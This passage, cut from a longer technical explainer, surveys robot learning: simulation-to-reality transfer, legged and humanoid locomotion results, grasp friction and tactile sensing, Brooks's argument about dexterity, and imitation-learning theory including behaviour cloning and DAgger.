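A made-up example shows the effect of the averaging. Suppose the floor can have five levels of friction, all equally likely. A long, leaning stride scores 100 points at the one level that suits it and 10 at the other four, while a shorter stride scores 70 at every level. A policy trained only at the favourable level will learn the long stride, and will slip if the real floor is different. Averaged over all five levels, the long stride scores 28 and the short one 70, so training favours the short stride and the policy doesn't learn to rely on a quirk of one simulator. In practice the policy trains on thousands of settings. The real robot is then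 roughly one more of them, and the engineers don't have to find the exact friction.

A policy can also adapt to each floor instead of using one compromise for all of them. Peng and colleagues gave theirs a memory of its recent movements and their results, so that it could infer the physics and adjust. They randomised 95 quantities for an arm that pushes a puck across a table, and the policy worked on the real arm without any real-world training.

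Randomising over a wide range makes the policy cautious, and a robot that performs well on average can still fall every time in some rare setting. Randomisation also covers only what the engineers thought to vary, a problem that Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) encountered with motors in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*.

### From four legs to two

Hwangbo and colleagues worked with ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog, built at ETH Zurich. Its joints contain springs, and nobody could write accurate equations for how the joints respond to a command. When the team trained policies with an idealised motor model, or with a detailed hand-made one tuned for over a week, the real robot could not take one step without falling.

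They solved this by recording more than a million samples of the joints' movements and torques, in under four minutes, and training a small network to predict the torque. The policy worked once the simulator included this network and 30 versions of the robot whose masses varied by up to 15%. ANYmal ran at 1.5 metres per second, 25% above its old record. When following random speed commands, it used 78 watts of mechanical power, against 97 for the best earlier controller. A separate policy got the robot back on its feet from all nine fallen positions that the team tried, including one almost upside down. Each training run took at most eleven hours.

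Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) next took ANYmal out of the laboratory in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*. Training directly on rough ground had failed, so they first trained a teacher policy that was given the exact shape of the simulated ground. They then trained a student to copy the teacher using only measurements of the robot's joints and tilt. Although the student had trained only on hard simulated ground, it walked through mud, snow, rubble and running water without cameras. In an underground DARPA contest, it controlled two robots through four 60-minute missions without a failure. It also developed a reflex that nobody had programmed, lifting a foot higher and trying again when the foot caught on a step.

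This result suggests that a simulator doesn't have to reproduce the world in detail. The policy's training included no mud, but it did include feet that slipped or landed at the wrong height, which produce sensor readings much like those from mud.

A blind robot has to bump into a step before it can climb it. Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, added depth sensors and trained the policy to adjust how much it relied on them. Such sensors can register snow as a gap and tall grass as a wall, and in these cases the policy relied on touch instead. With this policy, the ANYmal robot could climb 30.5 cm steps, while the blind controller began to fail at 20 cm. ANYmal also completed a 2.2 km mountain trail in 78 minutes, two minutes longer than a hiking planner suggests for a person. It did not fall, and it stopped only to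 have its battery changed and a loose shoe fixed.

Training time has shrunk since then. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) moved the whole process onto a graphics card, and Seo's group has now done the same for humanoids, which are harder to balance. Researchers have also largely stopped writing a new reward for each skill. They record people moving and reward the robot for copying them, which is called *motion tracking*. *HuMiT* (2026), a system that lets a person steer a humanoid with their own body, uses the reward

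$$r = \sum_i w_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{e_i}{\delta_i^2}\right).$$

Each $e_i$ measures one kind of error, such as how far the body parts are from where the person's were, or how much their speeds differ. A perfect match gives the full weight $w_i$, and $\delta_i$ sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. The same formula now covers walking, dancing and crawling, because only the recording changes.

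The chip maker Nvidia has publicly taken this approach furthest. In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained one policy on 700 hours of recorded human movement, using 128 graphics chips for a week. In simulation it followed 99.6% of movements of types missing from its training data, and the smallest version of the network followed 98.0%. A real Unitree G1 completed 123 of 124 movements. The standard for simulated attempts was loose: they failed only if the height of the body, a hand or a foot strayed more than 25 cm from the recording. A high success rate therefore shows that the robot rarely falls, but shows little about how precisely it moves. The feet were off by an average of 54 mm on the real robot, compared with 29 mm in simulation.

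Such a policy can also control more than one robot. *MimicAll* (2026) trained a single policy on 4,096 simulated bodies from 16 humanoid families. The policy kept up with 98.3% of 30-second recordings on bodies it had trained on, and 93.5% on new variants from the same families.

Companies use the method too. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a balance controller that is a network with ten million adjustable values. It learned from over 1,000 hours of human movement in more than 200,000 simulated environments running in parallel. It sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. A second network chooses the movements, and the balance controller carries them out while keeping the robot balanced, though Figure published no fall rate. In a four-minute video, the robot empties and reloads a dishwasher. It pushes a drawer shut with its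 hip and raises the machine's door with one foot, which are kinds of contact that the robots of 2015 avoided.

### Racing in Beijing

Racing gives more objective measurements, because the organisers measure the course and the time. In April 2025, 21 humanoids started a half-marathon in Beijing and six finished (Mukherjee, 2026, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*). The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. A year later, more than 100 teams entered, and the phone maker Honor's robot Lightning won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The human record is 57 minutes and 20 seconds. The winning speed rose from 2.2 to 7.0 metres per second in twelve months.

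The robots also became less dependent on their handlers. In 2025 operators guided them along the whole route, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026), but Lightning navigated on its own. Only about 40% of entries in 2026 did so, according to Beijing Daily's *北京亦庄人形机器人半马全球招募正式启动* (2026), an announcement of the 2027 race. People steered the rest by remote control.

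Sprinting also improved. At robot games in Beijing in August 2026, Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026). The best time a year earlier was over 12 seconds, and Usain Bolt's record is 9.58 seconds. Another robot there ran 9.39 seconds, then lost its balance just after the finish and crashed (Global Times, *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal*, 2026).

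One of the robots that won at 400 metres ran with its hands in front of its face. Its engineers had designed a human-style arm swing, but in simulation its movement gradually departed from that design. In Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026), one of them explains that swinging the arms fast would have overheated the shoulder joints and used too much energy for the robot to finish.

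These races show that a two-legged robot can balance at speed. They are weaker evidence that it can walk through a house or a building site, because a road race has a known route and an even surface, and the robot carries nothing.

### Why walking came before handling

Walking involves few kinds of contact. Tedrake compares a robot's feet to small thrusters that work only when they touch the ground and can only push. The feet nearly always touch a large surface that doesn't move. A hand lifting a wet mug, by contrast, touches it at several small points, and the mug moves in response.

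Simple contact also takes little compute to simulate. In 2019, Hwangbo's simulator ran about a thousand times faster than real time on an ordinary computer, and the robot could cross mud without anyone having modeled it. Simulating fingers on an object is much less reliable.

Rewards are also easier to define for walking than for washing dishes. The simulator tracks the robot's speed and tilt at every moment, so it can score every movement immediately. "The dishes are clean and nothing is chipped" is much harder to turn into a number, and the score comes only at the end of a long job, when it is hard to tell which movement led to it.

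Walking also tolerates fairly large position errors. SONIC's feet were off by 54 mm and the robot stayed up, whereas an error of 17 mm is enough to miss a mug's handle. Walking needs little perception too, as the blind ANYmal showed.

By the evolutionary explanation of Moravec's paradox, walking should have been harder to reproduce in robots than tool use, because animals walked long before any of them used tools. The type of contact and the ease of scoring an attempt better fit the order in which robots gained these skills.

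### Rough ground, falls and power

Robots still have trouble on ground that leaves little room for error. *RPL* (2026) tested a humanoid on a course that included stepping stones and stairs, and the robot completed six of ten full runs. The stones were 25 cm long and the robot's foot 21 cm, leaving 2 cm to spare at each end, so slight sensor noise was enough to put a foot on the edge. In another failure, a load swinging from the robot's hook pulled its weight further sideways than it had experienced in training.

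Humanoid robots have become much better at getting up after a fall. In 2015, none of the fallen two-legged robots got up. In tests for *ReLoco* (2026), people disturbed a real humanoid 68 times, with kicks among other things, while it stood, walked or ran. It stayed up 21 times, fell and got up again 38 times, and its hardware protection cut in the other nine times. Getting up took about 2.6 seconds. These results depend on how hard the kicks were, so they don't give a fall rate for ordinary use. *UniReLo* (2026) uses a single policy to get up and walk on, and its tests included gravel and grass.

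A falling humanoid can injure a person, even if the robot can get up again. The usual safety measure for a factory arm is to cut its power, but a humanoid without power collapses. People also have little time to react, because a balance error doubles every 0.2 seconds. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) finds that existing industrial standards do not fully cover humanoids that work around people.

Walking also takes energy. Lee and colleagues measured the mechanical work that ANYmal's motors did per metre, divided by the robot's weight, and got 0.42 on moss, 0.69 in mud and 1.23 in thick vegetation. Walking a metre on moss therefore took as much work as lifting the robot 42 cm, and walking a metre through thick vegetation took as much as lifting it 1.23 m. These figures leave out the heat lost in the motors, which also limits running robots, whose hip joints need cooling after a long race.

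Hardware also breaks. In 2015, Atkeson's team could expect its robot to run for hours, or at most days, between failures. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026), a dissertation based on work with robots from four makers, describes breakdowns, scarce spare parts and long repairs as persistent bottlenecks.

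## Grasping and handling objects

Contact between a finger and an object starts and stops abruptly. Suppose a robot finger has a rubber pad that pushes back with 5 newtons for every millimetre the mug presses into it. To press with 5 newtons, roughly the weight of half a litre of water, the robot aims 1 mm past the mug's surface. If the camera places the mug 4 mm too far away, the finger presses with 25 newtons, and if it places the mug 4 mm too near, the finger stops 3 mm short and exerts no force. Stereo cameras half a metre away make errors of about 4 mm.

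Robots can tolerate larger errors when moving around than when handling objects. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, gives this as the main reason delivery and inspection robots are already in commercial use, while most robots that handle objects are still in laboratories.

### Friction and the two-finger grasp

Friction keeps a mug from sliding out of a robot's fingers. A finger that presses on a surface with force $N$ can resist a sideways force of up to $\mu N$ before it slips. The coefficient of friction $\mu$ depends on both materials and on any water or grease between them, so a robot can estimate it only roughly from camera images.

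The most common robot hand has two flat fingers that close in parallel. To check whether such a grasp will hold, engineers picture a cone at each contact, with its tip on the surface and its axis pointing straight into the object. The cone contains every direction in which the finger can push without slipping. The angle between its axis and its sides is $\arctan \mu$, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. This is about 27° for $\mu = 0.5$. The grasp can hold if the line between the two contacts lies inside both cones.

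Two opposite sides of a box pass this test easily, because the line meets both sides at a right angle. At $\mu = 0.5$, the fingers will slide if the line leans 30° from the axis of either cone. Squeezing harder doesn't help, because the sideways force grows in proportion to the friction. The fingers also need soft pads, since an object held at two hard points can still spin around the line between them.

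The robot must also squeeze hard enough to carry the weight. If the fingers press on two upright sides of an object of mass $m$, each can carry up to $\mu N$, so together they need

$$2\mu N \ge mg, \qquad \text{or} \qquad N \ge \frac{mg}{2\mu}.$$

For a 0.5 kg mug and a friction coefficient of $\mu = 0.5$, each finger has to press with at least 0.5 × 9.8 / (2 × 0.5), or 4.9 newtons. If water halves the friction, the minimum doubles to 9.8 newtons. Accelerating the dry mug upward at 2 metres per second squared raises the minimum from 4.9 to 5.9 newtons. A robot that always squeezed with 20 newtons would hold the mug in all these cases, but would crush a paper cup.

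The assumptions behind this calculation don't hold for cloth. Figure notes that a towel has no single correct place to grasp and that a slight slip of one finger can make it bunch up or fall.

### Learning to grasp

The friction test needs the exact shape of the object and the exact position of the fingers, which a real robot doesn't have. Mahler, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Dex-Net 2.0*, used the test to produce training data instead. They took 1,500 3D models of objects and computed up to 100 two-finger grasps for each. They checked how well each grasp would hold when the object's position, the gripper's position and the friction varied at random. Finally, they rendered the depth images that a camera above the table would record, with added noise. This gave 6.7 million examples without any real grasps.

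If $u$ is a grasp, $y$ is the depth image, and $S$ is 1 when the grasp holds and 0 when it doesn't, then the network learns to estimate

$$Q(u,y) = \mathbb{E}[S \mid u, y],$$

the chance that the grasp will hold, given what the camera shows. The robot proposes several hundred grasps that pass the friction test, and the network picks the best of them. Planning took 0.8 seconds, a third of the time needed to match the scene to stored 3D models.

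The robot succeeded in 93% of its attempts on eight awkwardly shaped objects from its training set. On 40 household objects that were new to it, 68 of the 69 grasps that the network rated as reliable succeeded (99%), but this figure excludes the grasps rated as unreliable. Each object lay alone on the table, and the robot planned each grasp once and carried it out without correction.

Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, trained on real grasps and let the robot correct itself as it moved. Seven arms at Google made 580,000 grasp attempts over several weeks, using about 1,000 different objects and one ordinary colour camera per arm. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the arm ended up holding something above a set height, and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for each step taken. The network estimated the value of making movement $a$ in situation $s$, and training pushed its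 estimates towards

$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A movement just before a successful lift gets a high value. Over many updates, some of that value passes back to earlier movements that made the lift possible, such as pushing a block away from its neighbours.

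The arms succeeded in 96% of attempts on objects they had never handled. They had learned to probe objects, push them apart and grasp again after a slip, although nobody had programmed any of this. But the reward counted any object lifted out of the bin, so the arms did not have to find a particular object or put it anywhere.

Grasping is now reliable in settings designed for it. The roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed put the success rate of commercial warehouse robots above 99%. Grasping remains the weak point in less controlled settings. *TiPToP* (2026) describes an arm that combines a learned grasp network with a planner and rearranges objects on request. The arm failed in 55 of 173 trials, and 31 of those failures were missed or unstable grasps.

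### Hands with several fingers

A two-finger gripper can hold a key, but it can't easily turn the key around without putting it down. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (OpenAI, 2019) describes a five-fingered robot hand that could turn and solve a Rubik's cube. An ordinary algorithm worked out which faces to turn, and a learned policy controlled the fingers. OpenAI trained the policy entirely in simulation with randomised physics, for the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice. The hand solved the cube 60% of the time when the solution took 15 face turns, but only 20% of the time when it took 26.

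Recent work suggests that touch sensors help, although OpenAI had concluded from an earlier experiment with a plain block that its hand didn't need them. *TactileLab* (2026) simulates soft fingertip sensors that measure how deeply an object presses into the pad and how far it drags the surface sideways. The drag matters because an object slips when the sideways force on it exceeds the friction limit. In simulated in-hand manipulation, policies with these readings learned faster and ended with higher rewards than policies that received only simple contact positions and forces.

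Robot hands grasp poorly when guided by touch alone. In *Blind Dexterous Grasping via Real2Sim2Real Tactile Policy Learning* (2026), a robot hand with no camera failed in 73 of 100 real-world attempts. It dropped the object during the lift in 35, closed without a proper hold in 15, and hit a safety limit in the other 23. Most of the test objects were rigid 3D-printed shapes, and the round and smooth ones slipped most often.

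Inserting one object into another requires the most precision. Rivière and Denain describe a robot that plugged in four types of rigid connector, including USB and HDMI. It succeeded every time but needed 27 seconds for each. Flexible cables are harder because they twist and sag, though the Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug them into battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed. A robot from ByteDance threaded shoelaces through eyelets in 83% of attempts, taking about five times as long as a person. Nobody has yet shown a robot connecting the cables inside a cramped PC case.

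Some engineers try to reduce the precision a robot hand needs by making it softer. A 2018 article from Columbia Engineering describes latex fingers that bend around an object and scoop it up. They work on many shapes but have trouble putting a coin into a slot, which requires holding the coin firmly and feeling for the edges.

### How grasps fail

Many failed grasps are near misses. *Anchoring Attention in Clutter* (2026) classifies the failed grasps of a robot hand that picks objects from a crowded bin. In 36.1% of them, the hand reached for the seam between two touching objects and picked up either nothing or several objects. In another 21.3%, it closed above the object or hit the floor of the bin. The policy had often found the right object but chosen a bad place to hold it.

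Slipping during the lift accounted for a further 39.3%, either because the surface was smooth or because only some of the fingers had closed properly. *SynManDex* (2026), which generates grasps for five-fingered hands, reports that curved or slippery objects could pass its friction check beforehand and still slide out of the hand.

Robots also let go too early. When SynManDex's robot passed an object from one hand to the other, the first hand sometimes opened before the second had taken the weight. *Failing Forward* (2026) classified 424 failed attempts by another policy. The most common problem was failing to grasp the object, but in some attempts the robot released it too soon or the object toppled after being put down.

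Towels add their own problems. *Simple-to-Complex Structured Demonstrations for Vision-Language-Action Learning* (2026) counts failures in towel folding, including missing the cloth, losing hold of it, and getting stuck with it half folded.

A small error becomes a complete failure when the robot does not react to it. In *FoRe*, Peng, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe robot arms that miss an object and then move to the destination without it. They suggest that the policy relies too much on the arm's position. In nearly all its training demonstrations, an arm in that position was already holding the object, so the policy continues with the next step. The demonstrations also contain few second attempts.

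### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that training on video will not fix these problems, because video does not record what a hand feels. The business case for humanoids, he says, is that they could take over existing jobs without any changes to the workplace, and for that they need hands about as capable as a person's. Some companies hope to develop such hands by training on video of people at work. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes collecting this data with Brookfield, a company that owns more than 100,000 homes.

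People depend heavily on this information. In an experiment in Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. A human fingertip has about 1,000 touch receptors, some of which respond to the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip. A robot needs this warning when its estimate of the friction is wrong.

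Supporters of video training point to speech recognition, image labelling and language models, which improved enormously once networks learned directly from large amounts of data. Brooks replies that engineers had carefully prepared the data in all three cases. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, using methods telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs. Image networks are built to find the same pattern anywhere in a picture, and language models start from text that a program has cut into meaningful pieces. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

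Brooks also doubts that current policies learn the right thing. People seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, rather than reacting only to the latest sensor readings. He expects that a humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away from being profitable.

The match experiment supports a weaker conclusion than this. The woman did light the match, using her eyes and the feeling left in the rest of her hand and her muscles, and a household robot could be useful at a quarter of human speed. Dmitry Berenson, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, points out in the Columbia Engineering article that people with simple prosthetic hooks can tie their shoes, make a sandwich and get dressed, and he concludes that the intelligence behind the hand matters most. But the woman had years of practice with normal fingertips, and the cable that works many such hooks passes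 some force back to the wearer's shoulder, so neither case is much like a policy trained only on video.

### How far robots get by sight

Brooks accepts that robots can fold laundry without touch sensors, so their ability to do it does not refute him. He quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who observes that folding takes little force, that a precision of 1 to 3 cm is enough, and that a camera can show whether the fingers are holding the cloth.

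The results fit this description. According to Rivière and Denain, the company Physical Intelligence reports that its arms fold T-shirts and shorts 95% of the time, and harder items such as jeans 75% of the time. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, with a 99.4% success rate, at about 60% of a person's speed. Figure's towel-folding humanoid is a less clear example, because its network, shared with the package-sorting robot, probably received force measurements as well as images.

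Holson has also proposed 15 tasks that any eight-year-old can do, which Brooks uses to show how far robots have to go. Physical Intelligence attempted tasks from the list, training on less than nine hours of new data for most of them. Its robot unlocked a door with a key, which Holson had called extremely hard without force sensing, but it took about five times as long as a person. The average success rate across the tasks was around 52%. Robots that rely on sight can therefore do more than Brooks's argument suggests, but they are unreliable at the tasks he would expect them to find difficult.

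Those policies learned from demonstrations on robots. Figure's Helix 2.5 is a closer test of learning from people, because the company first trained it on a large collection of recorded human behaviour. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that it completed 237 of 420 attempts (56%) to fold towels, make beds and pick up toys in 30 homes that were new to it. The same system trained without the human recordings completed 9%. The recordings clearly helped, but a robot can handle toys, quilts and towels despite errors of a centimetre or more, so the result is little evidence of how well it would handle keys, matches or plugs.

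### What touch and force sensors add

The best direct evidence comes from the Toyota Research Institute. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) taught a robot arm several tasks by imitation and tested it 1,000 times. Each of the arm's two fingers had a cheap pad that measured pressure at 512 points. Within each task, they kept the demonstrations and the type of network fixed and varied only the sensors. Every policy could use two cameras that viewed the scene from a distance, and some could also use a wrist camera.

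| Task | Wrist camera | Successes without touch | Successes with touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a rigid block | yes | 15 of 25 (60%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| Place a block in a tight space | yes | 15 of 30 (50%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| Place a sponge without squashing it | yes | 19 of 25 (76%) | 22 of 25 (88%) |
| Put a straw through a lid | yes | 26 of 60 (43%) | 39 of 60 (65%) |
| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | no | 13 of 60 (22%) | 49 of 60 (82%) |
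| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | yes | 30 of 60 (50%) | 43 of 60 (72%) |
| Insert a plug | no | 9 of 60 (15%) | 28 of 60 (47%) |
| Insert a plug | yes | 20 of 60 (33%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| Wipe a whiteboard | no | 13 of 60 (22%) | 43 of 60 (72%) |
| Wipe a whiteboard | yes | 28 of 60 (47%) | 39 of 60 (65%) |

Touch made no difference when the arm placed a rigid block in plain view, and the small gains on the other two placing tasks could be due to chance. It helped most when the fingers or a bag hid the contact and there was no wrist camera. Even with a wrist camera, it added 17 to 22 percentage points on the last four tasks. Chance could occasionally produce one gap of that size in 60 attempts, but it is unlikely to produce four in the same direction.

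In the whiteboard task without a wrist camera, touch helped the robot both pick up the eraser and keep it pressed against the board. The robot picked up the eraser in 48 of 60 trials with touch and 23 of 60 without. Once it had the eraser, it wiped at least half of the marked area in 43 of 48 cases with touch and 13 of 23 without.

The study covers one robot, one type of sensor and one training run per policy. It also bears on Brooks's claim that touch needs specially engineered processing. Yang and colleagues achieved large gains by simply turning the pressure readings into small greyscale images and feeding them to the same image network that processed the camera views.

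Touch readings seem to help more when a policy processes them better. In *ForeTac-VLA* (2026), a policy that relied on vision and language succeeded in 58.75% of 80 attempts, 20 at each of four tasks. Appending touch readings to its input raised this to 68.75%, a difference of eight successes, which could be luck. A network that learned which touch readings to combine with which parts of the image and instruction reached 80%. *TacForeSight* (2026) found that simply joining force and touch readings worked poorly when something disturbed the robot.

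Pre-training on large amounts of touch data may not be necessary. *SimpleTouch* (2026) added a touch module, trained only on the tasks at hand, to a general robot policy. The combined system succeeded in 71.3% of attempts at four real tasks, compared with 62.5% for a competing method that had such pre-training.

A robot trained with touch data may not need touch sensors once it is in use. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) trains a camera-only student policy to copy a teacher policy that uses touch. Average success on four real tasks rose from 50% to 72.5%. People similarly judge how hard to lift a familiar object by looking at it. The robot result supports Brooks on the value of touch data for training, but weakens the case that every working robot must have sensitive fingers.

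Force measurements help robots recover from failed grasps. *FoRe* uses one policy to reach and grasp, a second to carry and place, and a third to try again. A simple controller switches to the third when the gripper should be holding something but the measured force drops to almost nothing. The robot, an arm with a suction gripper, made 40 attempts at each of three kinds of task. Average success rose from 26.7% to 51.7% with one underlying model and from 48.3% to 70.0% with Physical Intelligence's $\pi_{0.5}$.

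The extra training accounts for part of this gain. In simulation, the complete system succeeded 87.6% of the time, compared with 74.3% when the controller ignored force, so the force signal itself added about 13 percentage points. The design is close to what Brooks recommends, a plan made of steps in which sensor readings determine when to move to the next step. The design cannot help if the gripper never touches the object.

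Figure, one of the two companies Brooks singled out for relying on video, also uses these sensors. Figure's *Scaling Helix* reports that the company's package-sorting robot handled parcels better after engineers added force measurements and a memory of recent positions. Because they added both at once, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the force measurements. The later Helix 02 has cameras in its palms and fingertip sensors that respond to a weight of three grams. Figure shows it unscrewing a bottle cap, picking a single pill out of a box and pushing exactly 5 ml out of a syringe, but gives no success rates.

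Even with both touch pads, a wrist camera and distant cameras, Yang's robot failed to insert the plug in half of its attempts.

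## Teaching a task by demonstration

The robot that kept failing to insert the plug had learned the task by copying a person. Factories have used a narrower form of demonstration since the 1960s, in which a technician saves the arm positions that the robot should repeat. The newer methods differ mainly in that they can handle more change between the demonstration and the job.

### Recording and adapting a movement

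Technicians usually program a factory arm with a *teach pendant*, a handheld controller whose buttons move the arm and save its positions. With *hand-guiding*, the motors carry the arm's weight while the technician pushes it along the path, which is quicker and takes less training. Both methods save only the arm's positions, so if a mug it was taught to pick up stands 3 cm further left, the gripper misses it. With a camera, the robot can measure the offset and shift all the saved positions by the same amount, but this fails if the mug is lying on its side or a plate is in the way.

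*Movement primitives* keep the shape of a movement and let its end point change. In the best-known kind, which dates from the early 2000s, each direction of movement follows an equation that in simplified form is

$$\ddot y = k\,(g-y) - d\,\dot y + f(t).$$

Here $y$ is the hand's position and $g$ is the goal. The terms with $k$ and $d$ act like a damped spring that pulls the hand to the goal. The term $f(t)$ is an extra push that gives the path its shape and fades to zero, so the hand always ends at $g$. One demonstration is enough to find $f$. The engineer records the position, speed and acceleration at every moment, puts them into the equation, and solves for $f$.

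The software changes $g$ to reach for a mug somewhere else and runs $f$ more slowly to slow the movement. But a primitive cannot adjust for anything that would have changed the shape of the person's movement, such as a plate in the way or a mug that needs a different grip. A separate program also has to find the mug and supply $g$.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers what the person was trying to achieve and lets the robot work out its own movements. The engineer lists relevant features, such as the mug's distance from the rack and from the other dishes. Software then searches for a reward, usually a weighted sum of these features, under which the person's behaviour scores better than the alternatives. A robot with the right reward can plan a path around a plate that was not there during the demonstration.

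Many rewards fit the same behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, so the method needs extra assumptions to choose one. The reward also can't depend on any feature the engineer left off the list. If the list omits how full the mug is, the robot may tilt a full mug while carrying it. The software has to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward, which requires a good model of the dishes or many trials.

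### Behaviour cloning

*Behaviour cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning, needs no object model, list of features or reward. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon described ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a van. Its inputs were a camera image of about 30 by 32 pixels and readings from a laser range finder, and its output was a steering direction. Pomerleau first trained it on simulated pictures of roads. Later versions learned from a few minutes of a person's driving.

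If $o$ is what the robot senses and $a$ is what the person did at that moment, training looks for the policy $\pi_\theta$ with the smallest average squared error:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\pi_\theta(o)-a\big\|^2 .$$

This is supervised learning, as in training an image classifier, except that the output is a movement instead of a category. Robot arms took longer than vans because their policies had to find small objects in full-size images. Tedrake traces the term *visuomotor policy*, meaning a network that turns pixels into movements, to 2016 work by Sergey Levine and others.

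Pomerleau ran into the main weakness of teaching by demonstration early. A good driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the recordings never show the view from the edge of the road or the steering needed to get back. He had software shift each image sideways, as if the van had strayed, and calculate the steering that would return it to the lane. That worked because a road is nearly flat and its geometry is simple. No similar calculation gives the right correction when a robot hand has nudged a wet mug under a plate.

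### Why small mistakes grow

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic estimate of the damage. Suppose a job has $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (completely wrong). In the situations that the expert gets into, the policy chooses the wrong action with probability $e_t$ at step $t$, and these probabilities average $e$. Before its first mistake, the robot is in the same situations as the expert. After a mistake at step $t$, it may be somewhere the demonstrations never covered, and in the worst case it does everything wrong for the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. The extra cost is therefore at most

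$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \;=\; T^2 e .$$

For a job of 100 steps and an average error of 1%, the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100. This is the same total as getting every step wrong, so the bound rules nothing out. A policy can do this badly. Suppose it always gets the first step wrong and would copy the expert perfectly on the other 99. Its average error is 1%, but if the first mistake puts it in unknown territory, it may fail at all 100 steps. If the mistakes are spread evenly, the sum is about 50, and the chance of at least one mistake is 63%.

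A robot that receives 50 commands a second takes 100 steps in two seconds. The arms that missed an object and then moved to the destination without it were in a situation the demonstrations had not shown. The bound is only a worst case, though, and a hand that drifts by 2 mm may still be well within what the demonstrations covered.

### Asking the expert again

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

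1. Train a policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Let the robot do the job with this policy, and record every situation it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and go back to step 2.

In early rounds the expert can control the robot for some of the steps, so that it spends less time in situations that a better policy would never reach.

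The data now covers the places where the robot goes. Let $u$ be the largest extra cost that one wrong action causes if the expert takes over immediately. If the policy's error on its own situations is $e$, its total extra cost is at most $uTe$, which grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. With $u=5$ and $e=0.01$, the bound for the 100-step job is 5 instead of 100. The gain depends on the expert being able to recover from the policy's mistakes. If the robot drops a wine glass, no expert can undo the damage, so $u$ may be as large as $T$, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than the old one.

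Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Mario Bros. and handwriting recognition. With a real arm, the third step, labelling the recordings with the correct actions, is laborious. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, call such corrections time-consuming and unnatural for a person who teleoperates the robot. Teleoperators steer by watching the arm respond and correcting it. To label a recording, they would have to say which joint angles they would have commanded at each of 50 moments a second, while the arm follows commands that are not their own. Each round also means running an unfinished policy on real hardware, and DAgger's guarantee requires more rounds for longer tasks.

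Jolting the arm during the demonstrations puts recoveries in the recordings, which avoids the repeated rounds. Zhao and colleagues rejected this method too, because a jolt can ruin the whole attempt in fine work.

### When the penalty vanishes and when it explodes

The $T^2$ result suggested that roboticists should avoid plain behaviour cloning, but they kept using it, often successfully. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) counted mistakes per demonstration instead of per step and showed that, under certain conditions, the length of the task does not matter.

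As a simplified example, suppose there are a million candidate policies, one of them the expert's, and the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Training discards every candidate that disagrees with any action in 500 demonstrations. A standard argument gives 99% confidence that any remaining policy will make a mistake in at most 3.7% of new runs, because $\ln(10^6 \times 100)/500 \approx 0.037$. This limit does not depend on the number of steps in a run.

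The result requires training with the *log loss*, which penalises a policy more the lower the probability it gave to the expert's action. The candidate policies must include the expert's, and the same policy must act at every step. The total reward must also stay fixed however long the job is, as it does when the job either succeeds or fails. If every step earns its own reward, the reward lost relative to the expert grows in proportion to $T$, and if each step also has a separate policy, it grows with $T^2$ again. Under all these conditions, DAgger has no general advantage over plain cloning, though Foster and colleagues think it probably does help in practice. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer jobs did not make the copies worse.

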